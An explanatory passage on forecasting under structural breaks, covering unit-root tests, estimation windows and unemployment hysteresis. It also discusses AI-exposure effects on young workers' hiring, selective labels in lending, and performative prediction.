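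Change-point detection methods reveal almost nothing about how long a new regime will last. In the standard version, the analyst assumes the average duration in advance. If the assumed chance of change is 1 percent a month, every regime is expected to last 100 months on average, whether it is a permanent shift in shopping habits or a lockdown.

### Why detection does not settle duration

All these methods compare data from before and after a date. A lasting change and a passing one can look identical at first, so only a reversal, or a long wait without one, can tell them apart.

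Suppose a change has certainly happened, and lasting and passing changes are equally likely at first. Passing episodes end with a probability of 10 percent a month, so the chance that one survives n months is 0.9ⁿ. A lasting change always survives. By Bayes' rule, if nothing has reversed after n months,

P(lasting) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ) = 1 / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

This gives 65 percent after 6 months, 78 percent after 12 and 93 percent after 24. Reaching 95 percent takes 28 months. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

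| Assumptions | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds at first; passing episodes end at 10% a month | 65% | 78% | 93% |
| Only a 20% chance of a lasting change at first | 32% | 47% | 76% |
| Passing episodes end at 5% a month | 58% | 65% | 77% |
| Half of passing episodes end at 18% a month, half at 2% | 63% | 70% | 76% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because crises differ in length. The short ones end early, and the passing episodes that remain are slow to end, so they look very much like lasting changes. The average monthly chance of ending starts at 10 percent, as in the top row, but after two years of waiting it is much less certain that the change is lasting.

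More data from the same months doesn't help show whether a change is permanent. A lender with a million loans can measure the default rate six months into a crisis very precisely, but in the first row the chance that the new rate is permanent is still 65 percent. This is easy to overlook in machine learning, where a large dataset usually means a reliable answer. The relevant sample size is the number of months, or better still the number of past crises, and both are small.

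Detection delays reduce the certainty further. If a reversal takes six months to show up in the data, twelve months without a visible reversal provide only six months of evidence, and the probability in the first row falls from 78 percent to 65.

Knowing why conditions changed can help an analyst judge whether the change will last more than months of extra data would. If default rates are low because a law lets borrowers skip payments until a set date, the analyst has good reason to expect a change after that date, which no test on past default rates could provide. The analyst can account for this by adjusting the starting odds that the change is temporary or the chance that it ends in a given month.

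The distinction matters more the further ahead a model has to predict. In the first row, after six months, the probability that crisis conditions will still hold next month is 97 percent, since even a passing episode usually lasts one more month. The probability that they will hold a year from now is 75 percent. If loans default at 12 percent in the crisis and 2 percent otherwise, the best estimate of the default rate is 11.7 percent for next month and 9.5 percent for a year from now. A retailer that refits its sales forecast every week can therefore largely ignore the distinction, but anyone building a model that will stay in use for years has to consider it.

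### How one ignored break can make every shock look permanent

Ignoring a break also distorts a model's estimate of how long ordinary disturbances last. Economists describe the extreme case as a unit root. In the equation

yₜ = c + ρyₜ₋₁ + eₜ

the number ρ is the persistence, the share of a disturbance that remains one period later. If ρ is 1, the series has a unit root and the whole disturbance stays in the series forever. The standard tests start from the assumption that ρ is 1 and reject it only if the data show a clear enough pull back towards an average or a trend.

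Perron (1989) showed in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* that if a series returns to its trend but the trend shifts once, standard tests that leave out the shift can't reject a unit root, however long the series is.

For example, suppose each month's disturbance disappears completely by the next month, so the true ρ is 0. Halfway through the sample, the average rises once, permanently, by four times the standard deviation of the noise. An analyst who assumes a single average will see a long run of low values followed by a long run of high ones, estimate ρ at about 0.8, and wrongly conclude that the monthly disturbances are long-lasting too. With a rise of ten standard deviations, the estimate would be about 0.96.

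An isolated spike instead lowers the estimate of ρ, because a single extreme month followed by an ordinary one looks like a disturbance that faded immediately. This helps explain why pandemic data raised estimated persistence in some forecasting models and lowered it in others.

Perron tested a well-known collection of long American economic series for a unit root, allowing for one change in level at the crash of 1929. A similar test on quarterly output after the Second World War allowed for one change in the growth trend after the oil shock of 1973. With those shifts included, the tests rejected a unit root for most of the series. Perron concluded that the two events were the only shocks with persistent effects.

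Critics objected that Perron had picked 1929 and 1973 in hindsight. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, for the same reason that Chow's test misleads when the analyst chooses the date from the data. *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* (Byrne and Perman, 2006) surveys the tests that followed, many of which estimate the date from the data. Leaving out an early break can also cause the opposite error, in which a standard test rejects a unit root that is really there.

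The result changed a long debate about unemployment. Economists had often tested for hysteresis by checking whether the unemployment rate has a unit root, which would mean that a recession raises it permanently. Papell, Murray and Ghiblawi (2000), in *The Structure of Unemployment*, ran such tests on postwar data from sixteen OECD countries. Once they allowed for one break, they rejected a unit root in most of the countries, and measured persistence dropped sharply. In each country where they rejected a unit root, they found one or two breaks. Nearly all of these were increases, in line with the sustained rise in European unemployment. In the United States, long-term unemployment rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s.

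Later tests that pool many countries and allow for breaks have also tended to reject hysteresis, but the question is still open. *Testing Unemployment Hysteresis with Multi-Factor Panel Unit Root* (Konat and Cojkun, 2022) used a different pooled test and found hysteresis in ten selected OECD countries.

Rejecting a unit root in this way is weaker evidence against hysteresis than it sounds. The tests show that ordinary ups and downs in unemployment fade once the analyst sets aside one or two large increases. Those increases did not fade within the sample, and a recession may have caused them, for instance by keeping people out of work long enough to lose their skills. The finding is therefore consistent with most shocks fading and a few large ones having lasting effects. Neither a test that treats every shock alike nor a forecasting model with a single ρ can represent that pattern.

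### How much old data to keep

Even when an analyst is sure that a change has happened and will last, discarding all the data from before it is often a mistake. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show this in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, because the remaining data may be too few to give a stable estimate. Old data introduce bias, since they come from a different regime, but they reduce variance, the part of the error that comes from estimating on a small sample.

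The trade-off is easiest to see when the forecast is simply an average of past values. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, derive the expected squared error for this case. With a months from before the break, b months from after it, and a change of d standard deviations, it is

1 + d² × (a / (a + b))² + 1 / (a + b)

in units of the noise variance. The 1 is next month's own noise, which no forecaster can avoid. The middle term is the squared bias and the last is the variance. Take a series of 120 months in which the break came six months ago. The table leaves out the unavoidable 1:

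| Size of change (d) | Last 6 months only | Last 9 months | All 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.116 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.234 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.556 | 3.618 |

For the small change, it is best to ignore the break and use all the data. For the medium one, the best window includes three months from the old regime. For the large one, any old data make the forecast worse. Pesaran and Timmermann prove more generally that, in regression models, old data are more useful when the change is small, when few observations have accumulated since the break, and when the noise increased at the break. The last two conditions are typical of the early months of a crisis.

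*A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting* (Boot and Pick, 2017) examines how large a break has to be before a forecaster should act on it. If the forecaster knows the date of the break, using only the later data becomes worthwhile when the break shifts the forecast by more than one standard deviation of the forecast's estimation error, which is a change of 0.42 in the example above. If the date is unknown, the threshold can be up to three times as high. In a large collection of American economic series, breaks that mattered for forecasting were only a third to a half as common as Andrews's test indicated, and forecasts that responded only to those breaks were more accurate on average.

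Choosing the best window of past data requires knowing when the break happened and how large it was, and both are hard to estimate soon afterward. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 observations with a break after the 75th. Even when the break was large, the Bai–Perron method placed it at the 62nd observation on average. Their formula for the ideal mix of old and new data generally did slightly worse than discarding all data from before the estimated break, because the formula requires more estimates.

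A forecaster can also avoid choosing a break date by fitting the same model on many windows, all ending today but starting at different times, and averaging the forecasts. In the same simulations, when the break was small, averaging reduced the squared error by 21 percent compared with using all the data, while cutting the data at the estimated date reduced it by 14 percent. When the break was twice as large, cutting reduced the error by 60 percent and averaging by 44 percent.

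Pesaran and Pick tested averaged forecasts on weekly returns from twenty stock-index futures, up to November 2008. The averaged forecasts had a typical error about 3 percent lower than forecasts using only data since the last estimated break, and the improvement was statistically significant in 40 to 45 percent of the series. But their error was only about 0.2 percent lower than that of forecasts using all the data, so most of the benefit came from not relying on the estimated breaks.

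Hansen concludes from Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations that complicated procedures improve forecasts little, so a forecaster may as well test for a break, discard the data before it and apply some economic judgment. The simulations support this for large, obvious breaks, but Boot and Pick's argument is stronger for small or recent ones, since a forecaster who reacts to every statistically significant break will often throw away useful data.

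### When the recent months are the abnormal ones

The advice so far depends on Pesaran and Timmermann's explicit assumption that no new break occurs during the forecast period, but the end of a crisis is such a break.

Suppose the last six of the 120 months in the earlier example are a crisis in which the level is two standard deviations higher. If the crisis continues, a forecast from those six months has an avoidable squared error of 0.17, compared with 3.62 for a forecast from all 120. If the crisis ends, the errors are 4.17 and 0.02, respectively. Using only the crisis months therefore gives a lower expected error only if the chance that the crisis continues is above about 55 percent.

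In the first row of the earlier probability table, the bet is good even for a forecast a year ahead. But if lasting changes are less common, with a starting probability of 20 percent, the chance that a six-month-old crisis is still going a year later is about 51 percent, and the full record is the better choice. A forecaster who can estimate these probabilities would do better still by weighting the two forecasts by them.

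Averaging over windows of different lengths offers little protection, because every window runs up to today and includes the newest months. If the forecaster averages over all windows from 6 to 120 months long, the six crisis months make up 5 percent of the data but receive 16 percent of the weight. A discount factor also gives the newest months extra weight.

Pesaran and Timmermann also simulated series with breaks, including some that reverse, using 100 observations divided roughly into thirds. When the persistence of the series fell from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.5, using only the data since the last estimated break reduced the squared error by 42 percent compared with using all the data. When persistence fell from 0.9 to 0.7 and then returned to 0.9, the reduction was only 5 percent. When it rose from 0.3 to 0.5 and then returned to 0.3, discarding the older data made the forecasts slightly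 worse. In both reversals, the oldest data came from the regime that had returned, so discarding them along with the middle third removed useful evidence.

In all these methods, the only choice is where the window starts. When a crisis has just ended, starting the window later removes normal months from before the crisis, so crisis months make up a larger share of the remaining data. To keep the older data but leave out the crisis, the developer needs a window with a gap and has to decide where the gap begins and ends.

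## Labor markets after recessions: when a temporary shock leaves a lasting mark

Removing the crisis months from the training data works well if conditions return to what they were before the crisis. Labor markets sometimes recover only partway. Some people who lose their jobs in a recession are still out of work years after it ends, and a dataset that leaves out the recession contains nothing to explain why. Economists have studied this lasting effect, called hysteresis, since the 1980s and still disagree about how common it is.

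### A normal rate that moves

British unemployment averaged 1.9 percent in the 1960s. By 1985 it had reached 12 percent, and few forecasters expected it to fall much. The usual theory was that an economy has a normal rate of unemployment, at which inflation stays steady, and that unemployment gradually returns to that rate after a shock. If 12 percent was far above that rate, inflation should have been falling fast, but it rose from 4.4 percent in 1984 to 5.5 percent in 1985.

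Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, argued that the normal rate had followed actual unemployment upward. They cite estimates by Layard and colleagues that put Britain's normal rate at 2.4 percent in the late 1960s and 9.2 percent in the early 1980s. A simple equation expresses the idea:

u*ₜ = u*ₜ₋₁ + a(uₜ₋₁ − u*ₜ₋₁)

Here u is actual unemployment, u* is the normal rate, and a, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the normal rate moves each year toward the previous year's actual rate. If a is 0, the normal rate never changes and the effects of every recession eventually disappear. If a is 1, this year's normal rate equals last year's actual rate, and nothing pulls unemployment back to its earlier level.

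If the normal unemployment rate is 5 percent and a is 0.1, the normal rate rises each year by a tenth of the gap between actual and normal unemployment. Suppose a recession holds unemployment 4 points above normal in the first year, then 3, 2 and 1 points above in the next three. The normal rate rises by 1 point in all, so unemployment settles at 6 percent. The normal rate stays there until a boom holds unemployment below it for a while.

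In this equation, the effect is permanent whenever a is above 0, which is hysteresis in the strict mathematical sense. Blanchard and Summers also use the word for effects that fade very slowly. They fitted a one-line model to about a century of annual data and found that 93 percent of a deviation in unemployment remained a year later in Britain, and 90 percent in the United States. At those rates, a deviation takes more than nine years to halve in Britain and between six and seven in the United States.

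Most of the persistence in unemployment came from a few large shifts in its average level, such as Britain's shift to high unemployment between the wars. Blanchard and Summers did not think the historical series could show whether outside events had caused these shifts or a few years of high unemployment had triggered them. Comparisons between people and between places are more informative.

### Why people stay out of work

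People who are out of work lose practice and miss chances to learn new skills. Some become discouraged and stop looking, or retire early. Blanchard and Summers thought these effects were real but doubted that they explained everything. If early retirement is hard to reverse, it would be odd for many people to choose it because of a temporary slump.

A strong labor market can have lasting effects too. Blanchard and Summers cite work by Clark and Summers (1982) on American women after the Second World War. In 1950, women old enough to have worked during the war were more likely to be in the labor force than prewar trends implied, while women who had been too young were less likely to be.

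Blanchard and Summers preferred an explanation based on wage bargaining. In a simple example, a firm's 100 workers set the highest wage at which they expect all 100 to keep their jobs. Demand then drops unexpectedly, and the firm lays off 10 of them. If those 10 keep a say in the next round of bargaining, the group again chooses a wage at which it expects the firm to employ 100 workers, and employment recovers. If they lose their say, the remaining 90 choose a wage at which they expect the firm to employ only 90. When demand picks up, the 90 insiders take the gain as higher pay, and the firm does not rehire the 10 outsiders.

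In the extreme case where only current workers have a say, and leaving aside any steady drift, employment follows

nₜ = nₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where n is employment (in logarithms) and e is the unexpected part of the change in demand. Each shock then stays in the total forever. The full model softens this, because workers who know that a layoff would also cost them their say will accept lower pay to make a layoff less likely. Blanchard and Summers thought the theory fitted postwar Europe well and found much less hysteresis in the United States.

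Employers can also prolong unemployment if they take a long gap on a résumé as a bad sign. In a companion paper, *Hysteresis in Unemployment* (1986), Blanchard and Summers discuss theories in which the long-term unemployed put much less downward pressure on wages than people who have just lost a job. If so, even a large number of long-term unemployed people would do little to lower wages and thereby encourage hiring.

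### What employers make of a gap

The longer people have been unemployed, the less likely they are to find a job in the following month. This doesn't show that long unemployment itself reduces their chances, because the most employable people tend to find work first, and those still looking after a year may have had poor chances from the start.

Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, avoided this problem by sending 12,054 fictitious résumés to 3,040 advertised jobs in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas between August 2011 and July 2012. The jobs were in sales, customer service and office administration, and nearly every employer received four résumés. The researchers randomly assigned whether each applicant still had a job and, if not, how many months they had been out of work, from 1 to 36. Long gaps were therefore not associated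 with other weaknesses on the résumé, so any difference in response had to come from how employers interpreted the gap.

About 7 percent of applicants who had been out of work for one month were asked to interview. At eight months the figure was about 4 percent, a fall of roughly 45 percent, and it barely changed after that. Applicants who still had a job were less likely to be asked than those who had just lost one.

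The penalty depended heavily on the local job market. Kroft and colleagues estimated that in a city with about 9 percent unemployment, the sample average, an applicant eight months out of work was some 2.5 percentage points less likely to get a callback than one who had just lost a job. In a city with unemployment near 12 percent, the difference was less than half a point. By two of the three measures of local conditions, people with short gaps received fewer callbacks in weak markets than in strong ones, while people with long gaps received about as many in both. So employers in weak markets weren't necessarily kinder to the long-term unemployed.

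One explanation is that a gap in employment is weaker evidence about a person's ability when jobs are scarce. Suppose half of all newly unemployed people are strong candidates. In a good market, 30 percent of the strong candidates and 10 percent of the weak ones find a job each month. After eight months, only 12 percent of those still looking are strong. In a slump, when everyone's chances are a third as high, the figure is 36 percent. An employer who understands this will give the same eight-month gap less weight in a slump.

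The rival explanations fit less well. If employers worried only about lost skills, and skills faded at the same speed everywhere, the penalty would be the same in every city. If employers chose the applicant with the shortest gap, the penalty would be larger in weak markets, where each applicant has more competition.

The experiment measured callbacks, not hires. The applicants were 27 years old on average, so the results may not hold for older workers. They were also fictitious, so nobody could find out how well they would have done the job or whether employers were right about them.

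### People and places that a recession hit harder

The recession of 2007–09 raised unemployment much more in some parts of the United States than in others. Yagan (2019), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, used that difference, along with administrative records that follow individuals over time, to look for lasting damage to employment. For each percentage point the recession added to local unemployment, working-age people were over 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015. The losses were larger among older people and those with low earnings.

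Scaled up to the whole country, this effect would explain more than half of the age-adjusted fall in employment between 2007 and 2015. This national estimate is less certain than the local one, because comparing areas can't reveal effects they all shared.

By 2015 the unemployment rate was no longer much help in finding these losses. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, compared two million workers at the same firms in different places. Those who started the recession in a harder-hit area were 1 percentage point less likely to be employed in 2014, even though local unemployment rates had converged by then. In the working-paper version, Yagan concluded that people had left the labor force.

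The unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work, so it can recover when employment hasn't. If 760 of 1,000 adults have jobs and 40 are looking, the rate is 40 out of 800, or 5 percent. If 741 have jobs and 39 are looking, the rate is still 5 percent, although 19 fewer people are working.

Kahn (2010) and Oreopoulos and colleagues (2012) also found that finishing education in a recession has lasting effects on people's earnings, compared with those who started work at a better time. Fallick and Krolikowski (2018), in *Hysteresis in Employment among Disadvantaged Workers*, point out that such findings do not establish hysteresis in the economy as a whole. A person with more work experience may get a job that would otherwise have gone to someone with less, which changes who works but not how many people do.

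Fallick and Krolikowski's study, a Cleveland Fed working paper that the Minneapolis Fed reissued, uses aggregate data from all 50 states over about four decades. It focuses on men aged 25 to 54 with no more than a high school education. They estimated how strongly the share of these men with jobs depends on the same share a year earlier, after accounting for overall labor market conditions in both years, and found that 55 percent of a change carries over to the next year.

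A 1-point fall in the overall unemployment rate raises these men's employment rate by about 2 points. If the labor market then returns to normal, 1.1 points of the gain remain after one year, 0.6 after two and 0.3 after three. For men with a four-year college degree, the initial effect is only 0.6 points, and almost none of it remains after two years. High and low employment persisted to about the same degree, so a boom also leaves only a brief benefit. Fallick and Krolikowski also cite a 2001 study by Fleischman and Gallin, which followed groups of people born in the same years and found little persistence in their employment.

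After six years, these estimates imply a remaining effect of about 0.05 points, even for a group that recessions hit hard. Yagan's figure for the whole working-age population is more than 0.3. The estimates differ partly because Fallick and Krolikowski exclude any persistence that continuing labor market weakness can explain, while Yagan's working paper names persistently low demand for workers as one of the two best explanations for the losses, along with the decay of general skills. Fallick and Krolikowski also remove long-run trends before their analysis. They acknowledge that some of those trends, such as the growing number of people on disability benefits, may have begun in recessions, so their method could miss the longest-lasting damage.

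The studies also differ in that Yagan tracks people, while Fallick and Krolikowski track states. A state's employment rate can recover because newcomers take the jobs that laid-off workers never get back. The evidence is therefore stronger for lasting harm to individuals than for lasting harm to total employment.

### Recessions with and without a full return

Total employment recovers fully from some recessions and not from others. Ahn and Eo (2025), in *Hysteresis and the Role of Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity*, classified recessions in every American state from 1960 to 2023 using the number of jobs on company payrolls. In what they call a U-shaped recession, employment drops and then grows unusually fast until it is back on its earlier path. In an L-shaped recession, growth resumes at its ordinary pace, so employment stays below its earlier path. Their statistical model estimates the probability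 that a state was in a U-shaped recession, an L-shaped recession, or neither in each quarter.

Nationally, the 2007–09 recession was L-shaped in employment but U-shaped in GDP, though GDP took about five years to recover. The COVID-19 recession was U-shaped in most states, and is the clearest recent evidence that deep recessions don't always leave lasting damage. Such full recoveries had become rarer after the 1990s.

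The 2020 recovery may have been so complete because it was fast. In the equation for the normal rate, unemployment 8 points above normal for three months does only as much damage as unemployment 2 points above normal for a year. Many people were also back at work before reaching eight months of unemployment, the point at which callbacks bottomed out in the résumé experiment.

Individual states often departed from the national pattern. Louisiana had a U-shaped recession in 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, and North Dakota had an L-shaped one in 2015, when oil prices collapsed. New York and Wisconsin both had U-shaped recessions when the pandemic began. In 2021, Wisconsin had only a mild U-shaped downturn, but New York had a pronounced L-shaped recession, which Ahn and Eo attribute to severe damage in hospitality, tourism, retail and commercial real estate. A developer who assumed the pandemic's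 effects were over nationwide would have been wrong about New York.

In Ahn and Eo's study, states where more workers' pay stayed exactly the same during recessions were more likely to suffer lasting losses, probably because firms that can't cut wages cut jobs. Larger shocks also made an L-shaped recession more likely. Weak demand at first appeared about twice as strongly linked to lasting losses as supply problems, but the difference nearly vanished after Ahn and Eo accounted for the size of the shock.

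The classification depends on how the researchers chose to define full recovery. In their model, the rebound after a U-shaped recession takes five quarters, although other lengths gave similar results. Like the Bai–Perron method, the model needs data from after an episode to classify it.

### Young workers since 2022

American employers have hired fewer young people into certain jobs since 2022, and economists disagree about why. Hiring may recover as interest rates fall if high rates are the main cause, but the decline may last if AI is doing work that employers used to give to beginners.

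*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month through June 2026, and divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose.

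The gap comes from reduced hiring, because young workers in AI-exposed jobs were not leaving or losing them more often. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other researchers have found similarly weak hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022.

The timing fits both explanations. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) are among those who have suggested the rate increases as an alternative cause. Rodgers and Kassens (2026), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, argue that the business cycle is still responsible. They say firms are neither hiring nor firing much, which is hardest on people who don't yet have a job.

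Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by accounting for how strongly employment in each occupation had reacted to past rate changes. The gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Occupations that are sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, also tend to have little exposure to AI, so higher rates should have hurt the less exposed group more. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

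The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap, to about 9 points. This could mean that something else is hurting young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who followed the same method as closely as they could, did not find this in the payroll data.

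Choosing a baseline is difficult because the pandemic also produced a temporary boom. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. A researcher who used mid-2020 as the baseline would measure a 30-point decline, although about 13 points of it only reversed the boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues start in November 2022, when the two groups were roughly back to their earlier positions, and the decline from that point is 17 or 18 points. This is good evidence that the decline is more than a return to normal after the pandemic, but it doesn't identify the cause.

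The size of the decline is also uncertain. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sources' results are similar for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference.

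Interest rates alone now seem unlikely to explain the gap, which has outlasted the rate increases by years. AI's contribution is still unknown, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect. Even if the cause is temporary, people who failed to find a first job in these years may earn less long after hiring recovers, judging by the studies of recession graduates. A developer training a model on employment records from 2022 to 2026 can't yet know which patterns in them will last.

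### Consequences for training data

Deleting a crisis from the training data can be as serious a mistake as keeping it at full weight. A model trained without data from the 2007–09 recession and its aftermath would overestimate 2015 employment in the hardest-hit areas, especially among older and low-paid people. Waiting for local unemployment rates to return to normal before collecting new data wouldn't solve the problem, because those rates exclude people who have stopped looking for work.

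The spring of 2020 is a better candidate for deletion from the training data than 2008 and 2009 for most states' total employment, but the right choice depends on what the model predicts. A crisis with no lasting effect on the number of jobs may still have changed the prospects of the people who lost theirs. The model can learn this only if its data include each person's history, such as when a job ended and how bad the local labor market was at the time.

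Another problem with hiring models is that employers' choices are often the only outcome in the data. A company might train a model on past applications to predict which candidates its recruiters would call. Kroft and colleagues studied human recruiters, but their results suggest that such a model would treat an eight-month employment gap as a reason to reject someone because recruiters did, whether or not people with gaps perform worse. To remove biased or mistaken judgments from the data, the company would need a different outcome, such as job performance, which it has only for the people it hired.

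The model could also apply the recruiters' judgment in the wrong conditions. In the experiment, the penalty for a long gap was large where jobs were plentiful and nearly absent where they were scarce. A model trained in a strong market, without local unemployment as an input, would learn the large penalty and keep applying it to people who lost their jobs in a slump, when a long gap is much weaker evidence about the applicant.

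## How a model's own decisions keep old conditions alive

A hiring model trained on recruiters' choices repeats their judgments. If the model then makes the choices itself, it also determines which outcomes its developer will have for the next round of training, so a mistake can survive any amount of retraining.

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into groups, uses a model to estimate each group's default rate from past loans, and refuses any group whose estimate is above 10 percent. During a crisis, borrowers defaulted on 120 of the 1,000 loans to one group, so the estimate is 12 percent. The crisis ends and the group's true default rate returns to 6 percent. But the lender has stopped lending to the group, so it sees no new repayments or defaults. Each time the lender retrains the model, it uses the same 1,000 loans and gets the same 12 percent estimate.

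Giving older loans less weight doesn't change a group's estimated default rate if the lender has made no newer loans to that group. Halving the weight of the crisis loans turns 120 defaults out of 1,000 into 60 out of 500, which is still 12 percent. If the crisis loans eventually drop out of the training window, the lender has no data on the group and has to guess from other groups.

This is hysteresis in the strict sense. Today, one lender can accept the same applicants that another refuses because the first came out of the crisis with an estimated default rate of 9.9 percent, just under the cut-off, and the second with 10.1 percent, just over it. Unlike in Blanchard and Summers's equation for unemployment, a shock here has no lasting effect until the estimate crosses the cut-off, and after that no improvement among the applicants can undo it. If their true default rate fell to 1 percent,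 the lender that refuses them could learn this only from the records of lenders that had kept lending to the group.

An estimate that is too favorable corrects itself. Suppose emergency aid kept defaults down to 40 of 1,000 loans, and the true rate rises to 12 percent when the aid stops. The lender keeps lending and adds the losses to its records. At 300 loans a month, its estimated default rate reaches 10 percent after ten months. By then, about 360 of the 3,000 new loans have defaulted, so the correction is expensive, but it happens even if nobody suspects a mistake.

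Bad luck can have the same effect as a crisis, especially for small groups. If a group's true default rate is 6 percent and the lender has made only 50 loans to that group, there is about an 8 percent chance that six or more will default. That would put the estimated rate above 10 percent and end lending to the group.

### Outcomes that nobody records

Courts have the same selective labels problem as lenders, because a court finds out whether a defendant will return only if a judge grants bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, compares a model with human judges by using differences in leniency, because a lenient judge's cases include outcomes for some defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed. This method works only if someone approved such cases, and nobody did in the lending example.

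The gap in the data can be large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. About 46 percent came from people with credit scores below 660, and none of them received a loan. The cut-off may have been sensible, but LendingClub's loan records for that year could not show whether it was.

The data for judging a new system come from the system it is supposed to improve on, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, so selective labels also make a model look better than it is. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that retrained its model over 500 rounds, each time adding only the outcomes of applicants it had accepted. A test on accepted applicants suggested that about 1.4 percent of the loans the model approved would go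 bad, but the figure was about 21 percent on a representative sample of applicants.

The simulated model improved as its data accumulated, but its share of bad loans stayed about 6 percentage points higher, on average, than that of a model trained on every applicant's outcome. The simulated applicants never changed, whereas after a real crisis, the outcomes missing from the model's data would include those that could show the crisis was over.

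### Trial loans

The most direct remedy is to make some loans that the model would refuse. If the lender in the example makes 50 trial loans a month and 6 percent of them default, its estimate after n trial loans is

(120 + 0.06n) / (1,000 + n)

This reaches 10 percent after ten months, when n is 500, and ordinary lending resumes. In practice it would take longer, because loans take time to default or be repaid.

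Much of the delay comes from the 1,000 crisis loans, which still count in full. Halving their weight would cut the number of trial loans needed to 250, so a discount factor is useful once some new outcomes exist. A lender that looked only at the trial loans could learn even faster, because six or fewer defaults in the first 100 trial loans would have only about a 4 percent chance of occurring if the true default rate were still 12 percent.

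A lender that makes trial loans to people its model would reject loses money when the model is right about them. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66 percent of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of those Monedo had accepted normally. The random sample included some people Monedo would have accepted anyway, so the people it would normally have refused must have fallen behind even more often. A lender can limit its losses by keeping trial loans small and offering them to groups the model only narrowly rejects, but it then learns nothing about the groups rejected by a wider margin.

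Inferring the missing outcomes for refused applicants is cheaper. Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine methods of doing this on Monedo's data, and only four ranked better overall than ignoring refused applicants. Their own method did best, reducing the share of bad loans among the applicants it would accept from 23.9 to 22.1 percent. These methods rely mainly on loans already on file, which is a serious weakness after a crisis. A model trained on crisis loans would probably label the refused group as bad risks again, and the inferred outcomes would seem to confirm its mistake.

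### Predictions that change outcomes

In the lending example, the lender's decisions hide outcomes without changing them, but acting on a prediction can also change the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the larger payments make default more likely.

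Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when a developer keeps retraining on the newest data. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the smallest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. For loss functions that are smooth and curve upward strongly enough, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting point, if

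ε < γ / β

ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or parameters change. After each round of retraining, the parameters' distance from the stable point is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. If the conditions fail, retraining may still settle, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this isn't guaranteed.

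Suppose a group's default rate is 4 percent plus half of whatever rate the bank predicts. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. Here ε is 0.5. If a model trained on crisis data predicts 12 percent, the default rate will be 10 percent. The next model predicts 10 percent, which leads to a rate of 9 percent, and the predictions eventually settle at 8 percent. They would also settle at 8 percent if the first model had predicted 4 percent. So if the condition holds and the developer sees every outcome, the crisis has no permanent effect on the predictions.

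The stable point can still be bad. At 8 percent, the predictions match the outcomes, but half of the defaults happen only because the bank expected them. A stable model accurately predicts the data that its own use produces, but it may be badly wrong about what would happen under different decisions.

A stable model may not have the smallest error. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a stronger prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely. With both of the example's parameters set to 0.2, the stable model predicts a 75 percent chance, which matches the true chance exactly. A model that predicts 83 percent when the true chance is 77 percent has a slightly lower squared error, because its exaggerated prediction makes the outcome easier to predict.

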